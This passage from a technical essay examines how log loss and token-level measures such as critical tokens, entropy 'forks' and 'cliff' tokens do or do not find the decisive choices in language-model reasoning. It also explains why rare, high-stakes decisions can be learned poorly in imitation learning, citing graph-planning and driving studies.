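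A token with probability $q$ can raise or lower the success probability by at most $1-q$, so a token with a probability of 99% can change it by at most 1 point. The log loss on the token is $-\ln q$, so a token that raises or lowers the success probability by $\Delta$ has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-\Delta)$. For a change of 20 points, the loss is at least 0.22 nats. The bound applies to a demonstrator's tokens as well as the model's own.

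A token can have high loss without affecting the outcome. If there are five equally good ways to begin a sentence and the model gives them equal probability, the one it picks has a loss of 1.6 nats and no effect on the answer.

The token a model usually writes can also change the success probability by far less than the stakes. Suppose that deleting a backup always ruins the task and keeping it always saves the task, so the stakes are 1. An assistant that keeps the backup with probability 0.999 raises its success probability by only 0.001 when it keeps it. An assistant that deletes the backup with probability 0.999 lowers its success probability by only 0.001 when it deletes it, because it was already very likely to fail.

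### Tokens after which the answer is lost

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Rho-1, looked in *Critical Tokens Matter* for the point at which a wrong answer becomes inevitable. They ran 64 continuations from each token of an incorrect response. They call a token critical if it is the first after which all 64 continuations are wrong, and if the success probability stays below 5% after every later token.

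They found such a token in all 100 of the incorrect Llama-3-8B responses they took from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It is unsurprising that they nearly always found one, because a response that ends in a wrong answer must lose its last chance of reaching the right answer at some token.

In 65% of the GSM8K responses and 87% of the MATH responses, the critical token was different from the one people had marked as the error. In MATH, 56 critical tokens came before the marked error and 31 came after it. In one example, the critical token was the word "owed", and none of the continuations that kept it reached the right answer. Replacing it with "paid" made a right answer much more likely.

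The definition can miss the token that lowers the success probability most. If one token cuts it from 60% to 6% and a later one cuts it from 2% to zero, the later one counts as critical. The zero is also an estimate, since a true success probability of 4.6% would produce no right answers in 64 attempts about one time in 20.

Lin and colleagues then blocked the critical token and had the model choose another. About 30% of single attempts reached the right answer, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one right answer in 64 attempts. The 30% success rate is closer to a measure of the stakes than of the drop. If the model gave the critical token a probability of 90%, and the alternatives led to a right answer 30% of the time, the success probability before the token was 3%. Writing the critical token would then lower it by only 3 points, even though an alternative would have had a 30%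 chance of success.

Running continuations for a whole training set would have cost too much. By Lin and colleagues' count, it takes about 580,000 extra tokens for each GSM8K response and 7.6 million for each MATH response. They therefore trained one copy of the model on correct responses and another on incorrect ones, and scored each token by

$$\log s = (1+\beta)\log P^{+} - \beta \log P^{-} - \log Z,$$

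where $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities that the two copies give the token, $\beta$ is 1, and $Z$ makes the scores add up to 1. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong answers. On GSM8K this needs about 0.002% as many passes through the model as the continuations would.

They used the scores in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Their version, cDPO, weights each token of the worse response by $1-s$. Averaged over three models, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0% before training, 75.4% with the best alternative they tried, and 77.2% with cDPO. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 30.1%, 32.3% and 33.4%.

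These gains do not show that the method found the decisive tokens, because its weights depend partly on how surprising a token is, whatever its effect on the answer. Where the two copies agree, $s$ is the probability that both assign to the token. A harmless word with a probability of 20% then gets a weight of 0.8, and a token with a probability of 99% gets 0.01.

### Tokens at which the model is uncertain

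Entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the model already produces the probabilities. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for 20%.

Among common tokens, "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropy. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks because they see them as the tokens that set the direction of the model's output.

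To test this, they changed the sampling temperature separately for the forks and the other tokens. Making the model's choices less random at the forks lowered AIME scores more than doing so at the other tokens. Making choices more random worked much better at the forks than at the other tokens, where it could lead the model to write nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. Ordinary training of this kind gives every token in a response the same credit, but they updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

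Training on only the selected 20% of tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 45.6% to 56.7%, and its average over six benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7%. The average gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose AIME 2025 score rose by 0.83 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all of them.

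Arithmetic explains part of this result. Reinforcement learning, like log loss, changes the logit of a sampled token in proportion to $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with an entropy below 0.01 usually had a probability above 99.8%, so its update was already close to zero. Leaving out half the tokens therefore removes very little of the total update, but this can't explain why the larger models improved.

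A later experiment weakens the case for forks at 8 billion parameters. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same reinforcement-learning method on a random 20% of tokens, and it scored 42.6%, against 43.6% when trained on all of them. If a random fifth of the tokens works almost as well as all of them, matching ordinary training with the top fifth does not show that those tokens are special.

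In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues compared tokens with high next-token entropy against the alternatives:

| Tokens used for training | AIME | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| High next-token entropy only | 1.8% | 34.4% |

Training on only the high-entropy tokens matched ordinary training on average and did considerably worse on the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain at this model size, so the two studies do not conflict. Li and colleagues' result does not show whether training on a random fifth of the tokens would also have helped the 32-billion-parameter model.

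Li and colleagues mainly studied attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text when it writes a token. Its correlation with next-token entropy was only −0.19 over about 98,000 tokens. Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three reached 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score from training on all tokens. Training on all tokens, with weights that shifted over time from tokens with low attention entropy to those with high, raised the four-benchmark average to as much as 37.4%. These results suggest that tokens differ in what a model learns from them, but not that next-token entropy identifies the important ones.

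### Tokens that sharply lower the chance of success

Ko and colleagues measured the effect of each token, allowing for sampling noise. They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, a newer set of school word problems, 100 from MATH500 and the 30 from AIME 2025. Each model wrote one response to each problem, and the researchers ran 64 continuations from each position in the response. They stopped early if the success probability had been zero for 20 tokens in a row.

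A cliff token is one at which the estimated success probability falls by more than

$$0.1 + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}},$$

where $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the estimates before and after the token. The square root is the standard error of the difference. In practice the drop has to exceed between 18.0 and 24.1 points, depending on where it starts. Earlier work had used fixed cut-offs, such as the 20 points in the pivotal token search that Microsoft used for its Phi-4 model.

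Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs, spread over 358 of the 1,610 responses. Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 left 202.

Ko and colleagues then took the incorrect responses with at least one cliff and ran new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were right, compared with 23% of those from after it. With 64 attempts from before the cliff, every model solved each of these problems at least once. This is close to guaranteed, since a position only qualifies as a cliff if the success probability before it was at least 18%. The gap between 60% and 23% is better evidence, because they estimated it from fresh attempts.

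The same test shows that critical tokens come late. In 18 of 19 comparisons, attempts that started just before the first cliff succeeded more often than attempts that started just before the critical token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the average success rate over all incorrect responses was 43% from before the cliff and 12% from before the critical token, even though Ko and colleagues counted responses with no cliff as zero.

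The model still reached the right answer in 116 of the 358 responses (32.4%) that contained a cliff. In one AIME response by Qwen3-4B, the success probability fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. It recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected an arithmetic mistake it had made elsewhere in the response.

### How many cliffs are real

Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs into three kinds by how likely the model was to write them. A cliff is deterministic if it was the model's most likely token and the entropy was below 0.056 nats, which means its probability was above 99%. It is uncertain if it was the most likely token but the entropy was higher, and sampled-off if it was not the most likely token. The table leaves out uncertain cliffs.

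| Model | Near-certain tokens, share of all tokens | Near-certain tokens, share of cliffs | Non-favourites, share of all tokens | Non-favourites, share of cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 48% | 3.1% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 44% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64% | 30% | 3.5% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 45% | 2.7% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 22% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 17% | 4.0% | 55% |
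| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 9% | 3.6% | 62% |

Between 9% and 48% of cliffs were tokens that the model was almost certain to write. A token with a probability above 99% can lower the success probability by at most 1 point, but a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 18. Nearly all of the measured drop at these tokens must therefore be sampling error or an artefact of how the continuations were run, so these cliffs don't show that entropy misses up to half of the decisive tokens.

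False alarms on this scale are plausible. If a response's true success probability stayed at 50% throughout, chance alone would produce about three cliffs in every 1,000 tokens. Chance would also produce false cliffs among the less certain tokens. If it did so at the same rate per token, about 69% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B's responses would be false, compared with 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. These estimates are rough because the rate of false alarms also depends on how close the success probability is to 50%.

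The fresh continuations are consistent with them. Across all responses with a cliff, right and wrong, the average remeasured drop at the first cliff was about 8 points for Qwen3-8B and 26 points for Llama-3.1-8B. An 18-point drop that shrinks to 8 when remeasured was mostly noise in many cases.

Another check by Ko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they compared the success probability only at every fourth token, they detected 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the missed cliffs to drops that the model recovers from within a few tokens, but false alarms would also disappear at this spacing.

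This changes how to read two of their other findings. They report that near-certain cliffs become more common as models grow, and suggest that larger models make fewer errors by chance and more with high confidence. A simpler explanation is that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false alarms make up a larger share of the total. They also found that Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B nearly always favoured the same token at near-certain cliffs, and took this as a bias shared by the family. But two related models would probably agree on most near-certain tokens, whether or not anything went wrong there.

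The evidence is stronger for cliffs where the token was not the model's favourite. Non-favourite tokens are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues replaced each of the 17 non-favourite cliffs with the model's favourite token, and the success probability rose in 15 cases.

### Training on single tokens

Ko and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from the cliffs alone. They located cliffs in responses to 7,473 GSM8K training problems. At each cliff they tried the ten most likely tokens and ran 64 continuations from each, then paired the cliff token with every alternative that did not cause a cliff. Their method, Cliff-DPO, is preference training on these single-token pairs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on one kind of cliff at a time, with cDPO for comparison.

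| Model | Before training | Near-certain cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Non-favourite cliffs | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.4% |

Training on single tokens did about as well here as training on whole responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertain cliffs supplied about 21,000 training tokens, while cDPO used 3.2 million. On GSM1K, though, cDPO scored 2 points higher for that model and 1 point higher for Llama-3.2-1B.

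The kinds of cliff are hard to compare directly because there were more uncertain and non-favourite cliffs to train on than near-certain ones. When Ko and colleagues cut the three sets to the same size, the gaps on GSM8K shrank to a point or less for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the near-certain cliffs did best on both sets of word problems. Near-certain cliffs are probably false alarms, but training on them still improved the two smaller models by about 2 points. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the training procedure and not from correcting decisive mistakes.

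### What uncertainty finds and what it misses

Real cliffs tend to occur where the model is uncertain. A favourite token can cause a drop of 18 points only if its probability is at most 82%, and the entropy at such a position is at least 0.47 nats. The non-favourite cliffs had average probabilities between 20% and 29%, or losses of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 nats. Looking at uncertain tokens is therefore a reasonable way to narrow the search for cliffs.

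However, most uncertain tokens are not cliffs. About a third of the tokens that Llama-3.1-8B wrote had an entropy above 0.056 nats, or about 66 in a 200-token response. About 10 of the 200 would be tokens other than the model's most likely choice, each with a loss of at least 0.69 nats. But the model averaged just over half a cliff per response, even counting false alarms. The rest of the uncertain tokens must be choices of wording, choices between methods that work equally well, or choices with effects too small to detect. Ko and colleagues count only drops, so a token that greatly improves the model's chances isn't a cliff either.

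A high entropy threshold tends to select tokens where the model has many plausible options. A choice between two options has an entropy above 0.672 only if the model gives each of them a probability between 40% and 60%, whereas a choice among three equally likely synonyms has an entropy of 1.10. If an assistant deletes the only backup 10% of the time, the entropy at that step is 0.325. If the threshold were near 0.672, training only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy would leave that step out, even in the attempts where the assistant deleted the backup and failed.

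Rarer mistakes are even harder to find. If the assistant deletes the backup one time in 1,000, the entropy is 0.008, lower than for about half of all tokens. Ko and colleagues' classification has a category for such events, in which the model picks a non-favourite token at a position where it is almost certain, but they found only six and left them out of the analysis. A study of 1,610 responses, with one response per problem, will rarely include a mistake that happens once in 1,000 chances.

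Measuring drops in success probability is no better than entropy at finding confident mistakes, because the probability was already low before the model produced the wrong token. Blocking the token, as Lin and colleagues did, can reveal such a mistake, and so can comparing the model with a better teacher, as in TIP.

Another possible sign is sensitivity to the wording of the question. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, paste a model's response after a reworded version of the problem and mark the positions where the model now favours a different token. In 100 incorrect GSM8K responses, replacing the marked tokens improved accuracy more than replacing random tokens. This method needs no known answer, but it would miss mistakes that the model makes however the question is worded.

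Some studies cannot show whether uncertain tokens are decisive, because they define decisive tokens partly by uncertainty. In *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe critical tokens as positions where a wrong token can make a whole function fail. In one example, a model writes "self" where it needed "next", and builds the rest of the function around the wrong object. But when they label tokens for training, they count a token as critical if the model's top prediction is wrong, if its entropy is high, or if later tokens attend to it strongly. They do not run the program with and without the token. Their finding that 5% to 11% of tokens are critical, and that the model's errors and uncertainty concentrate there, follows largely from those rules.

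### Beyond right and wrong answers

All of these measurements treat every wrong answer as equally bad, so the measured stakes at a single token can never exceed 1. They don't distinguish a mistake that wastes a minute from one that destroys a company's records.

The method also finds nothing when a model has almost no chance of success. Llama-3.2-1B answered all 30 AIME problems wrong, and its success probability stayed below 5% throughout, so its responses contained no cliffs. For the same reason, the method would miss a decision that a model always gets wrong.

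Ko and colleagues measured models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they say the results may not extend to larger models, longer responses or other subjects. The studies by Lin, Wang and Ko and their colleagues also analysed text that the models wrote, whereas log loss scores a model on a demonstrator's text. Someone could apply the same measurement to demonstrations by cutting each one off at every token and having the model finish it. The tokens that raise the model's success probability most would be the ones it most needs to learn, and one could then compare their loss with that of the other tokens. This would require generating about 32 million tokens for each 1,000-token demonstration. It would also require a program that can mark the results, which many consequential tasks do not have.

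## Why rare decisions can be learned worst

A decisive choice may appear only a few times in a demonstrator's record. Log loss then gives it little weight, but low weight alone doesn't mean a model will learn it badly.

A model may fail to match the demonstrator at a rare decision because it sees too few examples, can't recognise the decision, or finishes training before learning it. An easier rule may also predict nearly everything else, and developers may choose the final model by its average loss.

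### Too few examples

A model could keep a separate tally of two possible actions for each context. Laplace's rule, a standard way to avoid probabilities of zero, adds one imaginary example of each action to each tally. If the demonstrator took the safe action in all $m$ recorded cases of a context, the model gives the other action a probability of $1/(m+2)$, which is 8.3% after 10 examples and about 0.1% after 1,000.

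In a record of $n$ decisions, a context with frequency $f$ appears about $nf$ times. If the wrong action does $S$ units of harm, mistakes in that context cost on average

$$f \times \frac{S}{nf+2} \approx \frac{S}{n}$$

units per decision, as long as $nf$ is much larger than 2. The frequency cancels out. A rare context goes wrong more often each time it comes up, but it comes up less often. Rarity therefore doesn't make a decision contribute more expected harm than a common one with the same stakes. Rare decisions dominate the harm only if their stakes are higher.

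The same calculation with $S = 1$ approximates the excess log loss, so every context adds about $1/n$ to it, whatever its stakes. In a record of a million commands, the error rate would be about 1 in 500,000 for a context that occurs half the time, and about 1 in 100 for one that occurs once in 10,000 commands. Both contexts add the same amount to the excess log loss, but anyone who meets the rare one faces a 1% chance of the wrong action.

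*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts, for each of a set of factual questions, the training documents that mention the same entities as the question and its answer. Language models, including one with 176 billion parameters, answered more accurately when the count was higher, and the paper gives both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but the paper estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on those questions. That estimate is too old to show how large the gap is now. Letting a model look up relevant documents while it answered made it less dependent on its training data.

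A driving experiment suggests that the same thing happens with actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies to imitate a program that drove in the CARLA simulator. The program had full access to the simulator's state, while the policies received only a camera image, their own speed and a navigation command. The policies reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data, though the paper gives no figures for this observation. The training loss was the absolute error of the controls rather than log loss, but its average also weights every recorded moment equally.

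Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most scenarios the best policy was the one trained on 10 hours. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, since most driving consists of a few simple behaviours that additional hours mainly repeat. The tally model does not explain this result, because in that model ten times as much data would cut the error in every context to about a tenth.

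A neural network shares parameters across contexts instead of keeping a separate tally for each, so training on common contexts often helps with rare decisions. For example, an assistant that has learned from thousands of records not to overwrite customers' files may need only a few examples to learn to be careful with a backup. Sharing parameters does harm when the rare context looks like a common one in which the demonstrator acts differently.

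### Too little capacity to tell contexts apart

An operator reviews payment requests, 1 in 1,000 of which is fraudulent. He approves 99% of the ordinary requests and none of the fraudulent ones. A model that learns from his decisions but cannot tell the two kinds apart minimises its log loss by predicting his overall approval rate, $0.999 \times 0.99$ or 98.9%, for every request. It therefore approves nearly every fraudulent payment.

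The excess log loss from this confusion is

$$0.999\,\Big(0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.989} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.011}\Big) + 0.001\,\ln\tfrac{1}{0.011} \approx 0.0046$$

nats per decision. (The fractions are rounded, but the result is not.) Nearly all of it comes from the last term. A fraudulent request costs 4.5 nats each time, but it comes up only once in 1,000 decisions. The lowest possible average loss is 0.056, because nobody can predict which ordinary requests the operator will refuse, and the confused model's average is 0.0605.

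Learning other distinctions may reduce the loss more. For example, two groups of customers might each account for 10% of decisions, and the operator might use one of two greetings 65% of the time with the first group and 35% of the time with the second. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would use each greeting half the time, which adds 0.0091 nats per decision. For a model with room for only one of the two distinctions, learning the greetings lowers log loss twice as much as learning to recognise fraud.

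The strong gradient on surprising tokens does not solve this by itself. When the model lets requests proceed 98.9% of the time, a fraudulent case pushes the logit for proceeding down by 0.989, while an ordinary case pushes it up by only 0.00099 on average. The downward push is 999 times as strong, but ordinary cases are 999 times as common, so the total pushes cancel. The large corrections help only if something inside the network already responds at least slightly differently to fraudulent requests, because training can then strengthen that difference.

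A larger network is more likely to contain such a difference and has room for more distinctions. Codevilla and colleagues found that larger networks learned to react better to traffic lights and to moving cars and pedestrians. This doesn't show that the smaller networks had run out of capacity, since larger networks may also be easier to train. Size can't help if the input lacks the necessary information. If nothing in a payment request distinguishes fraud from ordinary business, even the largest model will let the payment proceed 98.9% of the time.

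### Learning the common patterns first

A model may learn a rare decision late even when it has enough examples and capacity. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn skills in separate chunks, in order of how often the training data require each one. They show that if skill frequencies follow a power law, the loss also falls as a power law, as it does when developers train larger models on more data. They confirmed this on small artificial datasets. For language models, they grouped tokens into skills automatically and found tentative evidence that the frequencies roughly follow the power law the theory needs. This is weaker evidence than observing a language model learn its skills in order of frequency.

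Frequency also only partly determines the order in which a network learns skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes the quantization model as ordering skills by usefulness. In its own model, a skill's usefulness is proportional to the number of additional tokens the network predicts better after learning it. A frequently needed skill may therefore come after a rarer one if the network already predicts most of the relevant tokens well without it. In both models, the order doesn't depend on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

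*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) examines how quickly models learn rarer skills. Plain stochastic gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, and a skill's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. If the $n$th most common skill has a frequency proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the remaining loss after $S$ steps is proportional to $S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. If the number of learned skills instead grows in proportion to the number of steps, the remaining loss is proportional to $S^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 2$, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many steps in the first case and twice as many in the second.

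The paper claims an inverse relation between frequency and learning time only for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. This can give parameters that mainly serve a rare skill larger updates than plain gradient descent would, but parameters shared by many skills benefit less.

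The large gradient on surprising tokens also speeds up the learning of rare decisions, but mostly at the start. Suppose a demonstrator choosing between two actions always takes the safe one, and each update is small and changes the two logits directly. The number of examples needed to reach odds of $r$ to one in favour of the safe action then grows in proportion to $r + \ln r$. Raising the safe action's probability from 90% to 99% takes about nine times as many examples as raising it from 50% to 90%, because the correction shrinks as the model improves. If the decision occurs once in 10,000 steps, each example requires 10,000 steps of training data. Training may quickly remove gross errors at a rare decision but leave a 5% or 10% chance of the wrong action for a long time.

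Learning common skills can also make rare ones easier to learn. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several accounts of the order of learning that do not rest on frequency alone. In one, by Michaud and colleagues (2025), broad training teaches the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model that already recognises backups and understands deletion has less to learn from a rare example that involves both.

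### One hard choice among easy steps

Developers usually train a model to predict each token from the demonstrator's previous tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Those tokens can make later predictions so easy that the model never learns the choice that the predictions depend on.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small planning task to isolate this problem. A graph has $d$ separate paths leading out of a start node. The model receives the graph's connections as a shuffled list, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice. After that, the model can look up the previous node in the list and write the node that follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting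 to its coach's cues.

Transformers and Mamba models were trained on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, the same as guessing among the $d$ paths. The models had learned to follow a path but not to choose the right one. When forced to take a random first node, nearly all of them followed that node's path to the end, even if it missed the goal.

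To choose the first node, a model must trace the path back from the goal over several steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model could have learned these steps from the later nodes, but once it predicts those nodes with the lookup, it has to learn the whole procedure from the first node alone. A procedure with one wrong step usually gives a useless answer, so getting only some of the steps right doesn't lower the loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes time exponential in the number of steps.

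Two changes to training support their explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, each node followed from the one before, and they learned the task easily. When the researchers replaced the true previous nodes with a placeholder during training, which broke the lookup, some models solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not even fit the training data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained to predict masked tokens in varying orders solve the task reliably.

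The hard choice in this task comes up in every example, so it isn't rare. On a graph with two paths, guessing adds 0.69 nats of loss, or 0.14 nats per token on a five-node path, about 30 times the excess loss from the undetected fraud. The gradient on each example is also large, since the model gives the correct node a probability of only 50%. But half the examples push the model towards one path and half towards the other, so their gradients cancel until the network can connect the goal with the first node. A high loss therefore doesn't guarantee that training can fix the error.

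Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from the failure about next-token prediction in general. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced it, but found that models failed in the same way when they had to predict only the first node. The easy steps are therefore not a direct cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree, since they argue that the lookup removes the help the later nodes would have given. Frydenlund also found that small models could learn the task when each path's connections stayed together and in order, and that every such trial succeeded when the question came before the graph. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the shuffled list, which a model that reads only from left to right must piece together.

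Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later showed that such models can learn the original choice with ordinary teacher forcing after modest changes to the data. One change uses any node on the path as the training target instead of only the last one, and another mixes graphs of different sizes. Both changes leave the lookup available, so preventing it isn't necessary. According to Frydenlund, they give the model shorter versions of the backward search, from which it can build the full one. But all of his methods fail as the graphs grow, and he doesn't explain why the shorter versions are necessary.

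Frydenlund doubts that planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the models first had to list each path's first and last nodes as a pair, in sorted order. They often identified which path came next in the list but still could not trace it, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 trials. He concludes that in more complex tasks the problem will be much weaker than Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested, or absent.

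*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares ordinary training with training that also predicts one or more tokens further ahead. On graphs with two paths, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data, while predicting one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. Both kinds of model generated one token at a time, so the difference came from training. On binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the lookup fails, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models but still did worse than multi-token training in most settings.

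Huang and colleagues also tested logic puzzles that require finding values to satisfy a set of conditions. Models trained the ordinary way solved 10% of them, while models trained to predict seven tokens ahead solved 87%. On arithmetic puzzles the gain was much smaller, from 60% to 65%. Their analysis of a simplified network suggests that the extra prediction gives the first layer a clean signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then work backwards from it. Some leading language models, including DeepSeek-V3, train with multi-token prediction.

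Objectives of this kind may make next-token predictions worse. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) finds that several of them consistently do. A developer who compared models only by next-token log loss would then reject the better planner.

Ordinary next-token training can also succeed if the model learns the graph beforehand. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to memorise the connections of one fixed graph as well as to write paths through it. The model then found paths to goals that had never appeared in its path-finding examples, even on massive graphs. They think that it stores the nodes in an arrangement that reflects distances across the whole graph, which reduces a search of many steps to a single easy step. Nagarajan also worked on the original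 study, which this one qualifies but does not withdraw. Together, the results suggest that a model may handle a rare decision better when it can draw on facts it learned earlier than when it must work everything out from the prompt.

### Copying the previous action

In driving, the easy pattern to learn is repeating the last action. A car waiting at a red light stays still for many consecutive recorded moments, and the demonstrator accelerates only when the light turns green. A policy that always repeated the last action would make one mistake in the whole recording, but it would never move the car if it were in control.

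If such changes make up 0.1% of decisions, a policy that ignores the camera and repeats the previous action with probability 99.9% has an average log loss of 0.0079. A policy that responds correctly to the lights but assigns 99% probability to the demonstrator's action at every step has an average loss of 0.0101. The copying policy has the lower loss, even though it is as likely to start moving on red as on green. At ten decisions a second, it would wait an average of 100 seconds before moving. A policy that responded to the lights and assigned nearly 100% probability to the routine actions would have a lower loss than either, so copying has the advantage only when such a policy is hard to learn.

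*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin, et al., 2021) makes the same argument for squared error, which engineers often use for continuous controls. If copying the previous action is wrong by one unit each time the action changes and right everywhere else, its average error equals the share of changes in the data. Training favors copying over the best driving policy whenever that share is smaller than the driving policy's average error. More data of the same kind does not change either number.

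Codevilla and colleagues saw this in their simulator and called it the inertia problem. They counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. Requiring the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem, though some cars still got stuck. In a new town with new weather, this change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

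Wen and colleagues compared a driving policy that receives only the current image with one that also receives several earlier images, from which it can work out its own past actions. In dense traffic, the single-image policy completed 43% of test drives and the policy with a history completed 33%, although the extra images should help. On held-out recordings, the policy with a history made larger errors at moments of change and smaller errors elsewhere.

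To find the moments of change, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone and marked the moments it predicted badly. Giving those moments more weight in training raised the success rate of the policy with a history to 43%. When they also removed the car's speed from the input, so that earlier images became necessary, the single-image policy succeeded 9% of the time, and the policy with a history succeeded 26% of the time with ordinary training and 37% with weighted training. DAgger, which asks the demonstrator for extra labels while the learner drives, reached only 28% with 120,000 of them.

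*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) tests the copying more directly by intervening on the policy's input. The ordinary policy with a history repeated its previous action regardless of the current scene in nearly half the cases. The paper's method reduced this to 16%.

Part of the problem comes from how the network learns rather than from the loss it minimizes. In the version without speed, weighted training gave lower errors than ordinary training both at changes and elsewhere. Its overall unweighted error was therefore lower even on the training data, although ordinary training minimizes that error directly. With very heavy weights, however, the policy fitted ordinary moments badly and sometimes could not stay in its lane, as one would expect if the network could not fit both kinds of moment well.

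### Choosing a model by its average loss

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. Codevilla and colleagues measured the error on two hours of held-out driving every 20,000 training steps and stopped training once it had risen for three checks.

Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest average loss can discard progress on a rare decision. For example, a model might begin to overfit its routine tokens between two checkpoints, which raises their loss by 0.001 nats each. Meanwhile, its probability of taking the correct action in a context that occurs once in 10,000 tokens might rise from 10% to 90%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00022 nats, so the average still rises by about 0.0008 nats, and the developer keeps the earlier checkpoint, which gets the rare decision wrong nine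 times in ten.

Noise can hide such an improvement even when nothing else gets worse. A held-out set of 100,000 tokens would contain about ten examples of that context. If the difference in loss between two checkpoints varies by about 0.5 nats from token to token, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0016 nats, seven times the improvement.

The results of Wen and colleagues show that a developer who compares training methods by average error can pick the worse driver. In the version of the task with speed in the input, weighted training gave a slightly higher average error on held-out recordings than ordinary training, but its policy completed 43% of test drives, compared with 33% for ordinary training. Because this compares two methods, it doesn't directly measure the harm from choosing between checkpoints of a single run.

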